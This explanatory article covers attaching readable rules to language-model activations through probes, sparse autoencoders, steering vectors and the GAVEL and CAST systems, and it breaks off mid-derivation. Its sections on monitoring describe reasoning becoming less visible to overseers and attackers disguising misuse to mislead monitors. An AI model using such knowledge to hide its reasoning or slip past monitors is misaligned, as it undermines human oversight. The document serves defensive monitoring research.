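# Attaching symbolic rules to the internal signals of neural networks

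## What it means to attach rules to a neural network

A neural network is a program that computes with long lists of numbers. Training on examples determines how it turns one list into the next, and the numbers in between have no labels. A symbolic rule is a statement of the form "if this condition holds, then take this action", written in terms a person can read and change. Attaching a rule to a network means testing some of those internal numbers while the network runs and changing what it does next when the condition holds. Most of the work concerns language models, the networks behind chatbots. The ambition to join logic to neural networks is much older than language models. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts titled the 1943 paper that began neural network research "A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity".

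Supporters claim that attached rules help people both understand and control a network. Neither claim follows from the other, because a rule may reliably change a network's behaviour while misdescribing what happens inside it, or describe the network accurately without giving people a way to change anything. Judging either claim requires some vocabulary.

### What there is to read inside a network

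A language model splits text into tokens, pieces roughly the size of a short word, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers, each performing one stage of the computation. The numbers at one layer for one token are called a hidden state, or activation. In a large model, each hidden state contains thousands of numbers.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds to the hidden state rather than replacing it. The running total is called the residual stream. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a review of the field by Sawant and Krejčí (2026), compares it to a shared memory that every layer draws on and adds to. If h is the state that enters a layer and f(h) is what the layer computes, the state that leaves is h + f(h). This formula leaves out that a layer's attention mechanism also draws on the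 states of earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the final state into a score for every possible next token. This additive design makes it practical to attach an outside program. If the program adds a few numbers to the stream after layer 10, every layer from 11 onward computes with them as though layer 10 had produced them. Changing the hidden state in this way with the result of a rule is called write-back.

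Reading is harder than writing, because single numbers in the hidden state rarely mean anything on their own. Networks store more concepts than they have neurons (the individual units of a layer) by spreading each concept over many neurons, along directions that are nearly at right angles to one another. Researchers call this superposition. As a result, any one neuron responds to several unrelated things. The useful unit is therefore the feature, a direction or pattern in the hidden state that tends to occur with something a person can name, such as French text or a polite tone. A feature may also be active where its name does not apply.

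Researchers use two tools to find features. The first is a probe, a small classifier trained to read one property from the hidden state. In its simplest form, it multiplies each number in the state h by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant b, giving a score w·h + b that is high when the property is present. Training a probe does not change the network. As Sawant and Krejčí point out, a successful probe shows that the hidden state contains the information, but not whether the network uses it.

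A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without a chosen property. It is a second network that takes a hidden state x and rewrites it as a much longer list z, perhaps 32 times as long, in which only a few entries are active at once:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), and x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here σ is a function that sets most entries to zero, the W's and b's are numbers that the SAE learns, and x̂ is an approximation of the original state, rebuilt from the few active entries. Each entry of z is a candidate feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction in the hidden state. People, or more often another language model, then name each entry based on the texts that activate it most strongly. Sawant and Krejčí note that an SAE may split one concept over several entries, or merge several related concepts into one.

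Directions also serve for writing. A steering vector is a fixed direction that someone adds to the hidden state to push the model's behaviour one way. One common recipe collects N pairs of texts, one with the wanted behaviour and one without, and averages the difference between the hidden states they produce at a given layer:

v = (1/N) Σ (a(xᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ⁻))

where a(x) is the hidden state for text x. Averaging over many pairs cancels most of what the texts do not have in common. An SAE feature can play the same part. When researchers at Anthropic held a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature of the model Claude 3 Sonnet at a high value, the model wrote as if it were the bridge. The effect of steering depends heavily on the layer, on the strength and on the prompt, and a vector that improves one behaviour may damage another.

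### Rules, operators and chaining

Logic works with propositions, which are statements that are true or false. A hidden state contains only numbers, so someone has to choose a threshold for counting a proposition as true. For example, "the text is a threat" might count as true when the threat probe's score exceeds 0.5. Three operators build new propositions from existing ones. "A AND B" is true when both A and B are true, "A OR B" is true when at least one of them is, and "NOT A" is true when A is false.

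A rule makes such a combination the condition for a consequence. One example in *LOGIC-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) is that if a circuit is complete and contains a light bulb, then the bulb glows. The consequence is itself a proposition, so it can help meet the condition of another rule. Suppose there is a second rule, that if the light bulb is glowing then the room is lit. Forward chaining starts from the known facts and repeatedly applies every rule whose condition holds, until nothing new follows. Given the two facts about the circuit, the first pass adds "the light bulb is glowing", the second adds "the room is lit", and the third adds nothing, so the procedure stops. It always stops with rules of this sort, because there are only finitely many propositions to add and no rule removes one.

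### A definition in three conditions

The link between a rule and a network is a coupling when it meets three conditions:

- it reads an internal signal of the network, rather than text that the network takes in or puts out;
- it tests an explicit rule that people can read and edit;
- it acts on the network while the network runs.

The smallest case that meets all three has a hidden state of three numbers, (0.9, 0.2, 0.4). The value of test A is the first number, and the value of test B is the sum of the other two. Each test is true when its value is more than 0.5. The rule subtracts 0.5 from the third number if both tests are true. A is 0.9 and B is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, so the rule fires, meaning that its action is carried out. The new state is (0.9, 0.2, −0.1). B is now 0.1, so the rule's action has made part of its own condition false.

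Nothing like this happens to the light bulb. B was true before the rule fired and false afterwards, so a record of the run has to note when each test took place. How often the rule fires also depends on how much it subtracts, a number that does not appear in its condition. Had it subtracted only 0.05, B would have fallen to 0.55 and stayed true, and the rule would have fired again. The second firing would have brought B to 0.50, which is not more than 0.5, and the rule would then have stopped firing.

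Two rules can trigger each other forever. Suppose a second rule adds 0.5 to the third number when A AND NOT B is true. After the original rule fires, A is true and B is false, so the new rule fires and restores (0.9, 0.2, 0.4), which triggers the original rule again. Each rule is easy to read and seems sensible on its own, but forward chaining is no longer guaranteed to stop, because write-back can make a true proposition false. A designer can prevent the cycle by allowing only one round of tests and one write per layer. Even then, the network's next layer adds its own output to the stream, and if that output puts 0.5 back into the third number, B becomes true again without any rule firing.

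### Hard cases

Plenty of familiar devices resemble couplings. The table applies the three conditions to six of them.

| Device | Reads an internal signal | Tests an explicit, editable rule | Acts on the running network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word filter on outputs | No | Yes | Only if it works during generation |
| Model that calls a calculator by writing text | No | Yes, for when to run the calculator | Yes, through text |
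| Single neuron with a threshold | Yes | No | Yes |
| Steering vector that is always on | No | No | Yes |
| Monitor on hidden states that only halts generation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rule extracted afterwards as a description | Yes | Yes | No |

A word filter's list of banned words is a fully explicit rule, but the filter checks only the text the model has already produced, so it misses the same content expressed in other words.

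A neuron is a harder case because it can compute logic exactly. If it has two inputs that are each 0 or 1, weights both by 1, and switches on when the sum exceeds 1.5, it computes AND. With a threshold of 0.5, it computes OR. But a neuron in a trained network has no statement of the condition that switches it on. That condition depends on a weighted sum of many inputs, most of which mix unrelated concepts. Anyone can change one of the weights, but nobody can tell from the weight what the change will mean. If a person starts from a written rule and sets the weights to match, the neuron comes closer to having a rule attached, at least until further training moves the weights away from the rule.

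Conditional activation steering is a coupling because it adds its vector only when the hidden state passes a test. An always-on steering vector acts on the network without testing anything, so it is not a coupling. If we counted it as a rule with an empty condition, "in all cases, add v", every constant in the network would also be a rule.

Reasonable people could disagree about whether a monitor that halts generation counts as a coupling. The *Technical primer* (2026) on monitorability from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describes a monitor as something that detects worrying behaviour and triggers "automated safeguards or human review". The usual monitor is another language model that reads an agent's actions and written reasoning, and it falls outside the definition because it reads text rather than internal signals. A monitor that tests hidden states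 against a written rule, as the safety system GAVEL does, meets the reading and rule conditions. It is less clear that it meets the action condition, because stopping a model changes none of the numbers inside it. The definition still includes it because the network would have produced more tokens without the rule. By the same reasoning, a monitor that only files an alert while generation continues is an observer rather than a coupling. The halting monitor does not write back to the network, so it avoids the loop in the toy example because a rule that ends the computation cannot disturb its own condition.

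An extracted rule is one that an algorithm derives from a trained network's internal signals. An example from an image classifier is "the image shows a bedroom if there is a bed and a pillow and no sink". The rule may summarise the network well or badly, but extracting it does not change how the network runs.

### Links that run through text

The calculator is an example of the most common way of joining language models to exact reasoning. The model writes a request in an agreed format, an ordinary program recognises the format and computes the answer, and the answer goes back into the text the model is processing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes the general form for logical problems as translating natural language into symbols, solving the problem, and translating the symbolic answer back.

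Logic-LM, the 2023 system that supplied the light bulb example, shows each step. A language model receives a problem in English, instructions on the grammar of a formal language and a few worked examples, and translates the problem into facts, rules and a query. A solver then works out the result. Pan and colleagues used four solvers for different types of problem: an expert system that chains rules forwards and backwards, a theorem prover for first-order logic (which can make statements about "all" and "some"), a constraint solver for puzzles about arrangements, and a solver for true-or-false assignments. Either a fixed set of rules or the language model turns the result into an English answer. If the solver rejects the formal version, the system sends the error message to the language model, which revises its translation. This repeats until there are no more errors or the system reaches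 a limit. On five sets of logic problems, with the models of the time, Pan and colleagues reported an average gain of 39.2% over asking the model directly and 18.4% over having it reason step by step.

The solver follows its rules without error, so the reasoning is sound as long as the translation is right. The difficulty is in getting the translation right. An error message can expose a malformed formula, but a well-formed formula that misstates the problem runs normally and yields a wrong answer with a valid proof. Some later systems produce several translations and take a majority vote. The choice of formal language also makes a large difference. *Adaptive Selection of Symbolic Languages for Improving LLM Logical Reasoning* (2025) reports that on one set of deduction puzzles, translating into true-or-false constraints gave 90% correct answers and translating into first-order logic gave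 42%, while on another set first-order logic reached 95.5% and the constraints 68.33%.

Experiments by He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, suggest when pairing a language model with a solver helps. They compared written step-by-step reasoning with solver code on several kinds of problem, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. On hard logic-grid puzzles, which require trying combinations and backtracking, the model solved 8.9% alone and 62.1% with a Python constraint solver and one worked example. On science questions that require a chain of inferences from everyday facts, it solved 81.8% alone but only 27.4% when it had to translate the problem into the logic language Prolog, because the translations left out steps that any reader would supply without noticing. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The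 division of labour they suggest, with the solver handling search and the model handling everyday inference, is more durable, since a solver can work through many combinations but cannot use a premise that nobody wrote down.

Logic-LM's solver works on the text the model writes and returns its answer as more text. It never uses the model's hidden states, so Logic-LM is not a coupling. Working on text has the advantage that words and formulas are already discrete, so no one has to pick a threshold. A coupling loses this advantage but gains access to signals that may never appear in the text. Translation errors are still possible, because a probe that misreads the hidden state results in a false premise for the rule, just as a bad formula does.

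Text-linked solvers and couplings both belong to neuro-symbolic AI, the field that combines neural networks with explicit symbols and logic. Belle and Marcus call the field a "broad church" in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*. The computer scientist Henry Kautz sorted its designs into six types by how the neural and symbolic parts fit together. A coupling that only reads activations and halts the model is closest to his "Neural | Symbolic" type, in which a network turns raw data into symbols and a separate reasoner works on them. A coupling with write-back comes closer to "Neural[Symbolic]", in which symbolic reasoning takes place inside the network.

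### Why read the inside at all

Rules are useful because people can read them before they go into use, change one clause without retraining the model, and check afterwards which rules fired and why. A filter or monitor on text has the same advantages, and for some years text seemed to be enough, because language models solve hard problems by writing out their reasoning first. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this written reasoning offers a rare chance to catch a model's intent to misbehave, but warned that the chance might be fragile.

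It has since begun to narrow. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI reported in December that the newest models increasingly solve hard problems with no visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. The technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some of the properties monitors depend on are weakening faster than AISI had expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces part of the trend to ordinary progress. Models that predict text better also reason better without writing anything down, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) can increase their control over what they do write. OpenAI acknowledges that both measures are imperfect stand-ins for how well a monitor would do,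 but expects monitoring to get harder as models become more capable.

If a model writes out less of its computation, its hidden state becomes more worth testing. This is a reason to try such tests, not evidence that they work, and AISI holds that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning. A rule over activations is only as good as the propositions it tests, and those depend on whether a score such as 0.6 reliably indicates what its label describes.

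## Turning internal signals into statements that a rule can test

A proposition about a network's internals rests on four choices. Someone has to pick a signal (say, the hidden states after layer 20), a way to turn it into a score, a threshold above which the proposition counts as true, and a span of tokens over which it counts. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, define the outcome for a text S in a form that amounts to

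P(S) = 1 if σ(f(X) + b) > τ, and 0 otherwise

where X stands for the hidden states of all the tokens in S at one layer. The function f turns them into a single number, b is a learned constant, σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1, and τ is the threshold. Only the 1 or the 0 reaches the rule. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.51 and 0.99 supply it with exactly the same fact.

### Three sources for the score

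The score that takes the least compute is the dot product v·h of a hidden state h with a single direction v. It grows as h extends further along v. The averaging method for steering vectors also produces such a direction. This score is coarse because one direction has to represent every form that a concept, such as a threat, can take.

More complex trained classifiers can detect patterns that no single direction captures. But any trained classifier may learn to separate its training examples by the wrong feature. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) documents probes for harmful intent that responded to individual words and so flagged harmless discussions of game strategy.

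With SAE features, the designer looks for one whose name matches the proposition, and there may not be one. For example, in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe on the model's internal states predicted errors in the reconstructed angle with an AUROC of 0.925. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) No single SAE feature passed the validation tests for the same property. The probe could combine all 256 numbers in the state, and evidently no single feature captured the information.

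In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison. They trained classifiers for 113 yes-or-no tasks on the raw hidden states of the language model Gemma 2 9B and on its SAE features. They then tested whether adding the SAE classifiers to the ordinary methods improved results. The SAE version did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding it slightly lowered overall test performance. SAEs brought no average gain when training data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, and they often did worse than plain logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts, such as by being in another language.

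The names did help with choosing features. For the task of spotting the phrase "living room", the eight features that best separated the training examples included one for objects and materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the feature that another language model ranked as most relevant raised the AUROC on altered texts by 0.024. Still, the evidence favours a trained classifier when the designer already knows which propositions a rule needs. ActivationReasoning, a system that chains rules into longer inferences, instead builds its concept detectors from SAE features.

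### Where to put the threshold

A good AUROC does not guarantee a usable threshold, because AUROC averages over every possible threshold and a monitor uses only one, usually among the highest scores. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a probe that predicts whether an AI agent will carry out instructions an attacker has planted in a tool's output. The probe had an AUROC of 0.922, but with the threshold set to allow false alarms in 5% of harmless cases, it caught none of the 38 harmful ones. Two other monitors on the same benchmark had thresholds set to allow 10% false alarms, but their rates on the test cases were 18.7% and 20.0%. Gao attributes this to a mismatch between the test cases and the ones used for calibration.

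In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) found, for each concept, the score that only 2% of tokens outside the concept exceed. (In image models, each token stands for a patch of the picture.) On one set of labelled images, even at the best layer, only about 40% of the tokens inside the concept exceeded that score. The rest were hard to tell from background, so no threshold could reliably classify individual tokens. Yet most images that contained the concept had at least one token with a very high score. Detection generally worked best when only the top-scoring 5–10% of the tokens inside the concept exceeded the threshold. A proposition about a whole image or passage can therefore be fairly reliable even when the same proposition about each of its tokens is not.

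The choice of threshold depends on which errors are worse. Kramár and colleagues, whose probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of errors. They gave a weight of 50 to a false alarm on ordinary traffic, 5 to a missed attack, and 2 to a false alarm on a harmless question about cybersecurity. These weights are a policy choice, and someone running a service for security professionals would presumably choose others.

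They also tried two thresholds. The system treats a request as harmless if its score is below the lower threshold and as an attack if it is above the upper one, and sends anything in between to a language model. Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using the probe or Gemini alone, though the error bars were wide. A rule system could likewise wait to act on a doubtful proposition until a second check has settled it.

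Checking a strict threshold takes more data than one might expect. To show with confidence 1 − δ that the false alarm rate is at most α, a designer needs at least

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

independent harmless cases. Gao works this out as 59 cases for a 5% rate at 95% confidence. For a 0.1% rate the same formula gives 2,995. One of Gao's benchmarks supplied only 23 suitable cases, too few to support any threshold at either 5% or 10%. The guarantee also lapses once the harmless cases in use stop resembling the ones in the sample.

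### From tokens to conversations

Most rules are about whole messages or conversations, so the scores of individual tokens have to be combined into one. Suppose that a conversation of 1,000 tokens contains one threatening sentence of 20 tokens, each with a score of 1, and that every other token scores 0. The average is 0.02 and the maximum is 1, so with a threshold of 0.5, only the maximum exceeds the threshold. But the maximum would also be 1 if the conversation contained no threat and a single token scored 1 by mistake. A compromise is to average over every stretch of ten tokens and take the highest of those averages, which gives 1 for the threat and 0.1 for the mistaken token.

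Kramár and colleagues measured how much this choice matters. They trained most of their probes only on short texts, then tested them on very long ones, including harmless prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| How the probe combines token scores | Long attacks missed | Harmless long texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Average with learned weights (attention probe) | 87.9% | 0.0% |
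| Highest value of a smoothed running score | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Sum of the maxima of 20 separate scores | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest weighted average over any 10 tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Averaging scores over a long text can hide a short attack, while taking the maximum over 900,000 tokens lets a single wrong score cause a false alarm. The 82% is an extreme case, since a similar maximum-based probe with fewer separate scores flagged 7.8%. Training the attention probe on long texts also solved the problem, at 22 times the training cost.

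No method of combining token scores is best for every proposition. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods on Llama 3.3 70B for the proposition that a conversation could have serious consequences in the real world. The plain average and two weighted averages did best, and the score of the last token alone did badly. Maxima did well on only one dataset, probably because the stakes of a conversation usually depend on the context as a whole. Goldberg and colleagues studied concepts that tend to show up strongly in a few tokens, and there the maximum beat the average on all six of their main collections of text and images. The best high-stakes probe caught only 43% of cases at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 55% for the best language model on the same task, so a rule that stops a model based on that proposition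 alone would miss most cases.

### How errors add up

A detector that looks almost perfect on single tokens can be useless over a conversation. If it fires wrongly on a share p of harmless tokens, and its errors on n tokens are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1% and n = 500, 39.4% of harmless conversations would set it off. The same formula applies to any repeated chance to fire. Gao gives the example of an agent that makes ten attempts at a task, where a 5% false alarm rate per attempt grows to 40.1% for the whole task.

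Combining detectors changes both kinds of error. Suppose two independent detectors, A and B, each have that 39.4% false alarm rate per conversation, and each detects its own concept in 90% of the conversations that contain it.

| Condition | True by mistake when neither concept is present | Correctly true when both are present |
|---|---|---|
| A | 39.4% | 90% |
| A AND B | 15.5% | 81% |
| A OR B | 63.2% | 99% |

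Joining detectors with AND raises precision but misses more cases, and OR has the opposite effect. Adding a third detector with AND would lower false alarms to 6.1% and the catch rate to 73%.

These figures are for a rule that spans the whole conversation, so A can fire on one token and B on another. If both had to fire on the same token, the chance of a mistake would be 0.001 × 0.001 per token, and the rate over 500 tokens would drop to 0.05%. But the rule would miss every scam that gains the victim's trust in one message and asks for money in the next.

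Applying NOT to a detector turns its false alarms into misses and its misses into false alarms. For example, the rule "threat AND NOT fiction" is meant to exempt novelists. If both detectors have the rates above, a villain's threat in a story triggers the rule when the threat detector fires and the fiction detector misses, which happens in only 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of cases. A real threat triggers it only if the fiction detector never fires during the conversation. Since that detector fires wrongly in 39.4% of conversations, the rule catches 0.9 × 0.606 = 55% of real threats instead of 90%. An exception added with NOT therefore needs a detector with few false alarms. NOT fiction is also true until the fiction detector fires, so a story that opens with the villain's threat can trigger the rule before any of the text shows that it is a story.

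All these figures assume independent errors, which real detectors seldom make. Without that assumption, as Gao notes, the false alarm rate per conversation can lie anywhere between p and np, here between 0.1% and 50%. Neighbouring tokens share a topic, so mistakes tend to cluster in a few conversations, and the true rate will often be below 39.4%. But if A and B raise false alarms on the same conversations, perhaps because both react to the word "account", combining them with AND removes none of those false alarms.

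### GAVEL's elements and rules

Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, put all these steps together in a working system. They took their model from cybersecurity, where defenders have long shared rule files for detection tools such as Snort and YARA, and they wanted rules about a language model's activations to circulate in the same way. Their propositions are 23 "cognitive elements", each meant to capture something a model may be doing or dealing with as it produces a token:

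- directives to the user: buy, click or enter, download or install, go somewhere, grant or approve, provide or give, send or transfer;
- tasks: create content, build trust, write database queries in the language SQL;
- behaviours: engage emotionally, threaten, spread hate speech, masquerade as human, flatter the user with excessive agreement, endorse conspiracies;
- topics: taxation, incorrect SQL, electoral politics, personal information, payment tools, LGBTQ+, ethnoracial identity.

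For each element, the team had GPT-4.1 write a set of short texts that express it, and used 300 per element for training. One example for "threaten" is "You will regret this unless you pay me." Feeding these texts to the monitored model gave weak signals, so the team told the model to revise each text while thinking about the element, and recorded its activations as it wrote the revision. This made the elements easier to tell apart. Because the sets are only text, another team can run them through a different model and train a detector for it.

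GAVEL uses the output of the attention mechanism, rather than the residual stream, from a block of middle and later layers (roughly 13 to 26 in Mistral-7B), and joins these outputs into one long list per token. Using attention outputs instead of activations from the feed-forward part of the same layers, which handles each token separately, raised the average share of misuse caught from 82.3% to 95.5%. Much of that gain came from one category, racism, where the rate rose from 31% to 100%. Without that category, the averages would be about 89% and 95%. The drop in false alarms on general harmless data, from 20.4% to 1.0%, is better evidence for using attention outputs.

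A small recurrent network, which reads tokens in order and carries a memory from one to the next, turns these lists into 23 probabilities. They do not have to sum to 1, so several elements can be present at once. Each training text illustrates a single element, but the network can apparently recognise mixtures, since 54% of the malicious dialogues it detected contained tokens with more than one active element. The network adds about 0.2 milliseconds per token to the 31.8 that Mistral-7B already takes.

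GAVEL then looks at a window of the last N tokens. It keeps a list of 23 entries, one per element, and sets an entry to 1 if that element exceeded its threshold on any token in the window. In the experiments, the window usually covered the whole conversation, so an element that appeared only in the second message would still count as present in the fifteenth.

Rules test this list. The published rule against phishing, which means luring people into giving up information or clicking a malicious link, reads:

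`refuse if task:creating_content AND (directive:click OR directive:grant OR directive:personal_information)`

Suppose a user asks for an email telling bank customers that their accounts are locked, and every threshold is 0.5. As the model starts on the email, "create content" reaches 0.92 and its entry becomes 1, so the condition is 1 AND (0 OR 0 OR 0), which is false. A hundred tokens later, the draft gets to the link and "click or enter" reaches 0.81. The condition becomes 1 AND (1 OR 0 OR 0), and the rule fires. A log can record which elements were responsible and on which tokens. For operators who want a graded score, GAVEL also takes the geometric mean of the probabilities that a rule joins by AND, here √(0.92 × 0.81) = 0.86. A high probability for one element cannot make up for a very low probability for another. If the second probability had been 0.01, the score would have been 0.10.

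If a gym asks for a newsletter with the line "click here for the new timetable", the same two elements are present and the rule fires again. An operator who sees this in the log could quickly edit the rule, without retraining, to require "personal information" as well as "click". This would allow the gym's newsletter, but also an email whose link only installs malware.

Readable rules also make it easier for people to catch mistakes, such as one in the paper's phishing rule. The formal version is c₈ ∧ (c₂ ∨ c₆ ∨ c₂₀), and the paper's list of elements defines c₆ as "provide or give". The worded version uses "grant or approve", which is c₅, so the two versions test different things.

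### How well GAVEL detects misuse

The main test covers nine kinds of misuse: phishing, attacks on databases, reinforcing delusions, anti-LGBTQ content, racism, election propaganda, tax scams, romance scams and online shopping scams. For each, GPT-4.1 wrote 150 conversations that contain the misuse and 500 harmless ones on closely related subjects, such as questions about the history of an ethnic group. The team set aside 50 of the 150 misuse conversations for choosing thresholds. GPT-5 checked the conversations, which have 7 to 18 exchanges each. The table gives averages over the nine categories with Mistral-7B as the monitored model. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of misuse caught and the share of harmless conversations not flagged.

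| Method | Basis for the decision | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | Rules over elements | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Activation classifier | Activations, trained on whole misuse categories | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | Text | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| RepBending | Whether an altered model refuses | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| CircuitBreakers | Whether an altered model refuses | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
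| OpenAI moderation | Text | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| JBShield | Hidden states | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| Conditional activation steering (detection step only) | Direction in the hidden state | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Perspective (Google) | Text | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.02 |

A tenth method, Legilimens, ran on Llama 2 instead of Mistral. It caught 96% of the misuse but also flagged 70% of the harmless conversations.

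We learn little about rules from several of these comparisons. Perspective, for example, scores toxicity, and a romance scam can be polite. The comparison with the activation classifier is more informative, because that classifier also works on attention outputs but was trained directly on the nine categories, with about a thousand malicious dialogues for each. GAVEL scores 0.96 against the classifier's 0.92, mostly because of its lead on phishing (0.97 against 0.82) and elections (0.98 against 0.75). Over the other seven categories both average about 0.96, and the classifier is ahead on tax scams and database attacks. Splitting a category into elements seems to help most when harmless conversations share its subject matter, as ordinary emails and questions about elections do.

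Rozenfeld and colleagues also ran GAVEL on 1,000 harmless dialogues from outside the test set, drawn from two existing collections. It flagged 8.8% of those from UltraChat and 0.8% of those from DialogueSum. The simpler activation classifier flagged fewer, at 3% and 0%. The near-zero false positive rate in the table applies to harmless conversations that GPT-4.1 wrote to order about nine known subjects. Even for conversations like these, the rate varies, since other experiments in the paper put it at 4% and 14% for shopping scams.

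Part of the explanation may be that a conversation counts as flagged when any of the nine rules fires. Nine independent rules, each wrongly flagging 1% of harmless conversations, would together flag about 8.6% of them. The long window also gives each rule more chances to go wrong. If 1 conversation in 1,000 were misuse and GAVEL caught nearly all of it, a false-alarm rate of 8.8% would mean more than 80 false alarms for each real case. That could be tolerable if an alarm triggers a second check that takes little compute, but hardly if it makes the model refuse.

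GAVEL's rules can stop the model, replace its output with a prepared answer or steer its activations, but the experiments measure only whether a rule detects the misuse. Rozenfeld and colleagues regard these responses as well established and did not test them. The results therefore do not show how often a refusal would come too late, after the model had produced the harmful part, or how a conversation would continue after a mistaken refusal.

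Given the same definitions and only the text of the conversations, GPT-4 matched GAVEL at detecting undisguised misuse. Both caught 94% of it on average, though GPT-4 also flagged 30% of the harmless conversations about elections. When attackers disguised the misuse or tried to mislead the monitor, GAVEL generally performed better than GPT-4.

### Who chooses the elements

GAVEL's researchers picked the 23 elements themselves. GAVEL recommends starting from one concrete kind of misuse, naming a few activities and topics that make it up, and then writing the rule. Elements that are too narrow make rules unwieldy, and elements that are too broad bring back the category classifier's false alarms. This approach ties the vocabulary to the misuse its designers were worried about. For example, the rule for tax scams is "threaten AND taxation", and in its test conversations a model impersonates a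 tax authority. A good score on those conversations shows that the elements fit the scenario the team chose them for.

A rule can express a distinction only if there is an element for it. The rule for the election propaganda category is "create content AND electoral politics", which covers a neutral guide to polling stations as well as a smear campaign. This works for an operator who wants no election content at all, but not for one who objects only to propaganda, because none of the 23 elements separates propaganda from information. GAVEL's syntax includes NOT, but none of the nine published rules uses it, and few elements would be useful with it. There are no elements for fiction, quotation or security training, the settings in which harmless text most resembles harmful text.

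Filling a gap in the vocabulary requires producing new texts, running them through the model and retraining the classifier, as well as editing the rule. When Rozenfeld and colleagues wanted to detect a model that slips advertising into medical advice, they needed elements for healthcare, deception, promotion and role play that the original list lacks. The resulting rule caught 73% of cases with 1% false positives, while GPT-4, working from the text, caught 24%. The team also built a tool in which language models propose the elements, write the texts and draft the rules. On samples from three outside collections, its rules caught between 76% and 98% of the harmful material, but the paper reports no false positive rates for them. The tool saves labour, but the people who read its rules did not choose what the words in them stand for.

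Some evidence suggests that the elements are more than lists of English words. Detectors trained on English texts worked almost as well on Spanish and Mandarin conversations in the four categories tested, catching between 86% and 98% of the misuse. But only intervening in the network can test whether a label such as "threaten" names a cause of the model's behaviour.

Even a complete vocabulary would leave out how the elements relate to each other. The list of 23 entries records that a threat and the topic of taxation both occurred, but not whether the threat was about tax. Both also occur when a user gets help with a tax return and then asks for a pirate's threatening speech. GAVEL's rules use only true-or-false propositions, so they can't express "the model threatens this person over that tax bill", which needs a logic that can refer to particular people and things.

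## Rules that change the network's activations

Once a rule's condition is true, the simplest thing it can do inside the network is add a steering vector. An always-on vector changes every hidden state at the chosen layer in the same way:

h' = h + α·v

where v is the vector and α its strength. The conditional version includes a switch f, which is 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it does not:

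h' = h + f(h)·α·v

The switch matters most for behaviour that nobody wants all the time, such as refusing. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) presents CAST, the standard design for such rules, and gives an example using the small language model Qwen 1.5. With an always-on refusal vector, the model declined to name two countries that use the euro. It answered when the vector had a switch, although it listed the European Union as one of the countries.

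### How CAST builds a rule

CAST uses a behaviour vector v to add and a condition vector c to test against, both derived from pairs of contrasting texts. For v, Lee and colleagues combined 100 everyday instructions with 100 typical openings of a refusal ("Sorry, I can't") or a compliant answer ("Sure! Let me"), making 10,000 pairs, and recorded the hidden states over those openings. For c, they paired 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts, 90 in each of 45 categories, with ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, and averaged the hidden states over each whole prompt.

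The same calculation then produces both vectors at each layer. It subtracts the midpoint μ between the two groups' averages from every hidden state, then finds the first principal component, which is the direction along which the results vary most. If harmful prompts differ from harmless ones more than prompts differ within each group, c runs from one group to the other. This is not guaranteed, because finding the direction of greatest variation doesn't use the labels. For example, if the prompts vary most in length, c may track length instead.

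A grid search picks the layer to test, the threshold θ and the direction of the comparison (above or below θ). It tries many combinations on the training prompts and keeps the one with the highest F1 score, a figure that is high only when a test catches most harmful prompts and flags few harmless ones. People set the strength α and the layers to steer by hand. The finished rule is

h' = h + f(sim(h, proj_c h))·α·v, with proj_c h = ((c·h)/(c·c))·c

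Here proj_c h is the part of h that lies along c, sim is cosine similarity, and f is 1 when the similarity falls on the chosen side of θ. In Hermes 2 Pro, a model with 8 billion parameters, the rule tests the condition at layer 7 and adds v at layers 15 and 17 to 24, with a strength of 1.7.

The test runs once, while the model processes the prompt. If it succeeds, the program adds v for every token the model then generates. Because the test doesn't run again after the program adds v, the rule cannot disturb its own condition the way the toy rule with three numbers did. It also cannot react if the answer turns harmful halfway through.

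### A similarity without a sign

CAST's similarity simplifies. The dot product of h with its projection is (c·h)²/|c|², and the projection has length |c·h|/|c|. Dividing the first by the product of the two lengths gives

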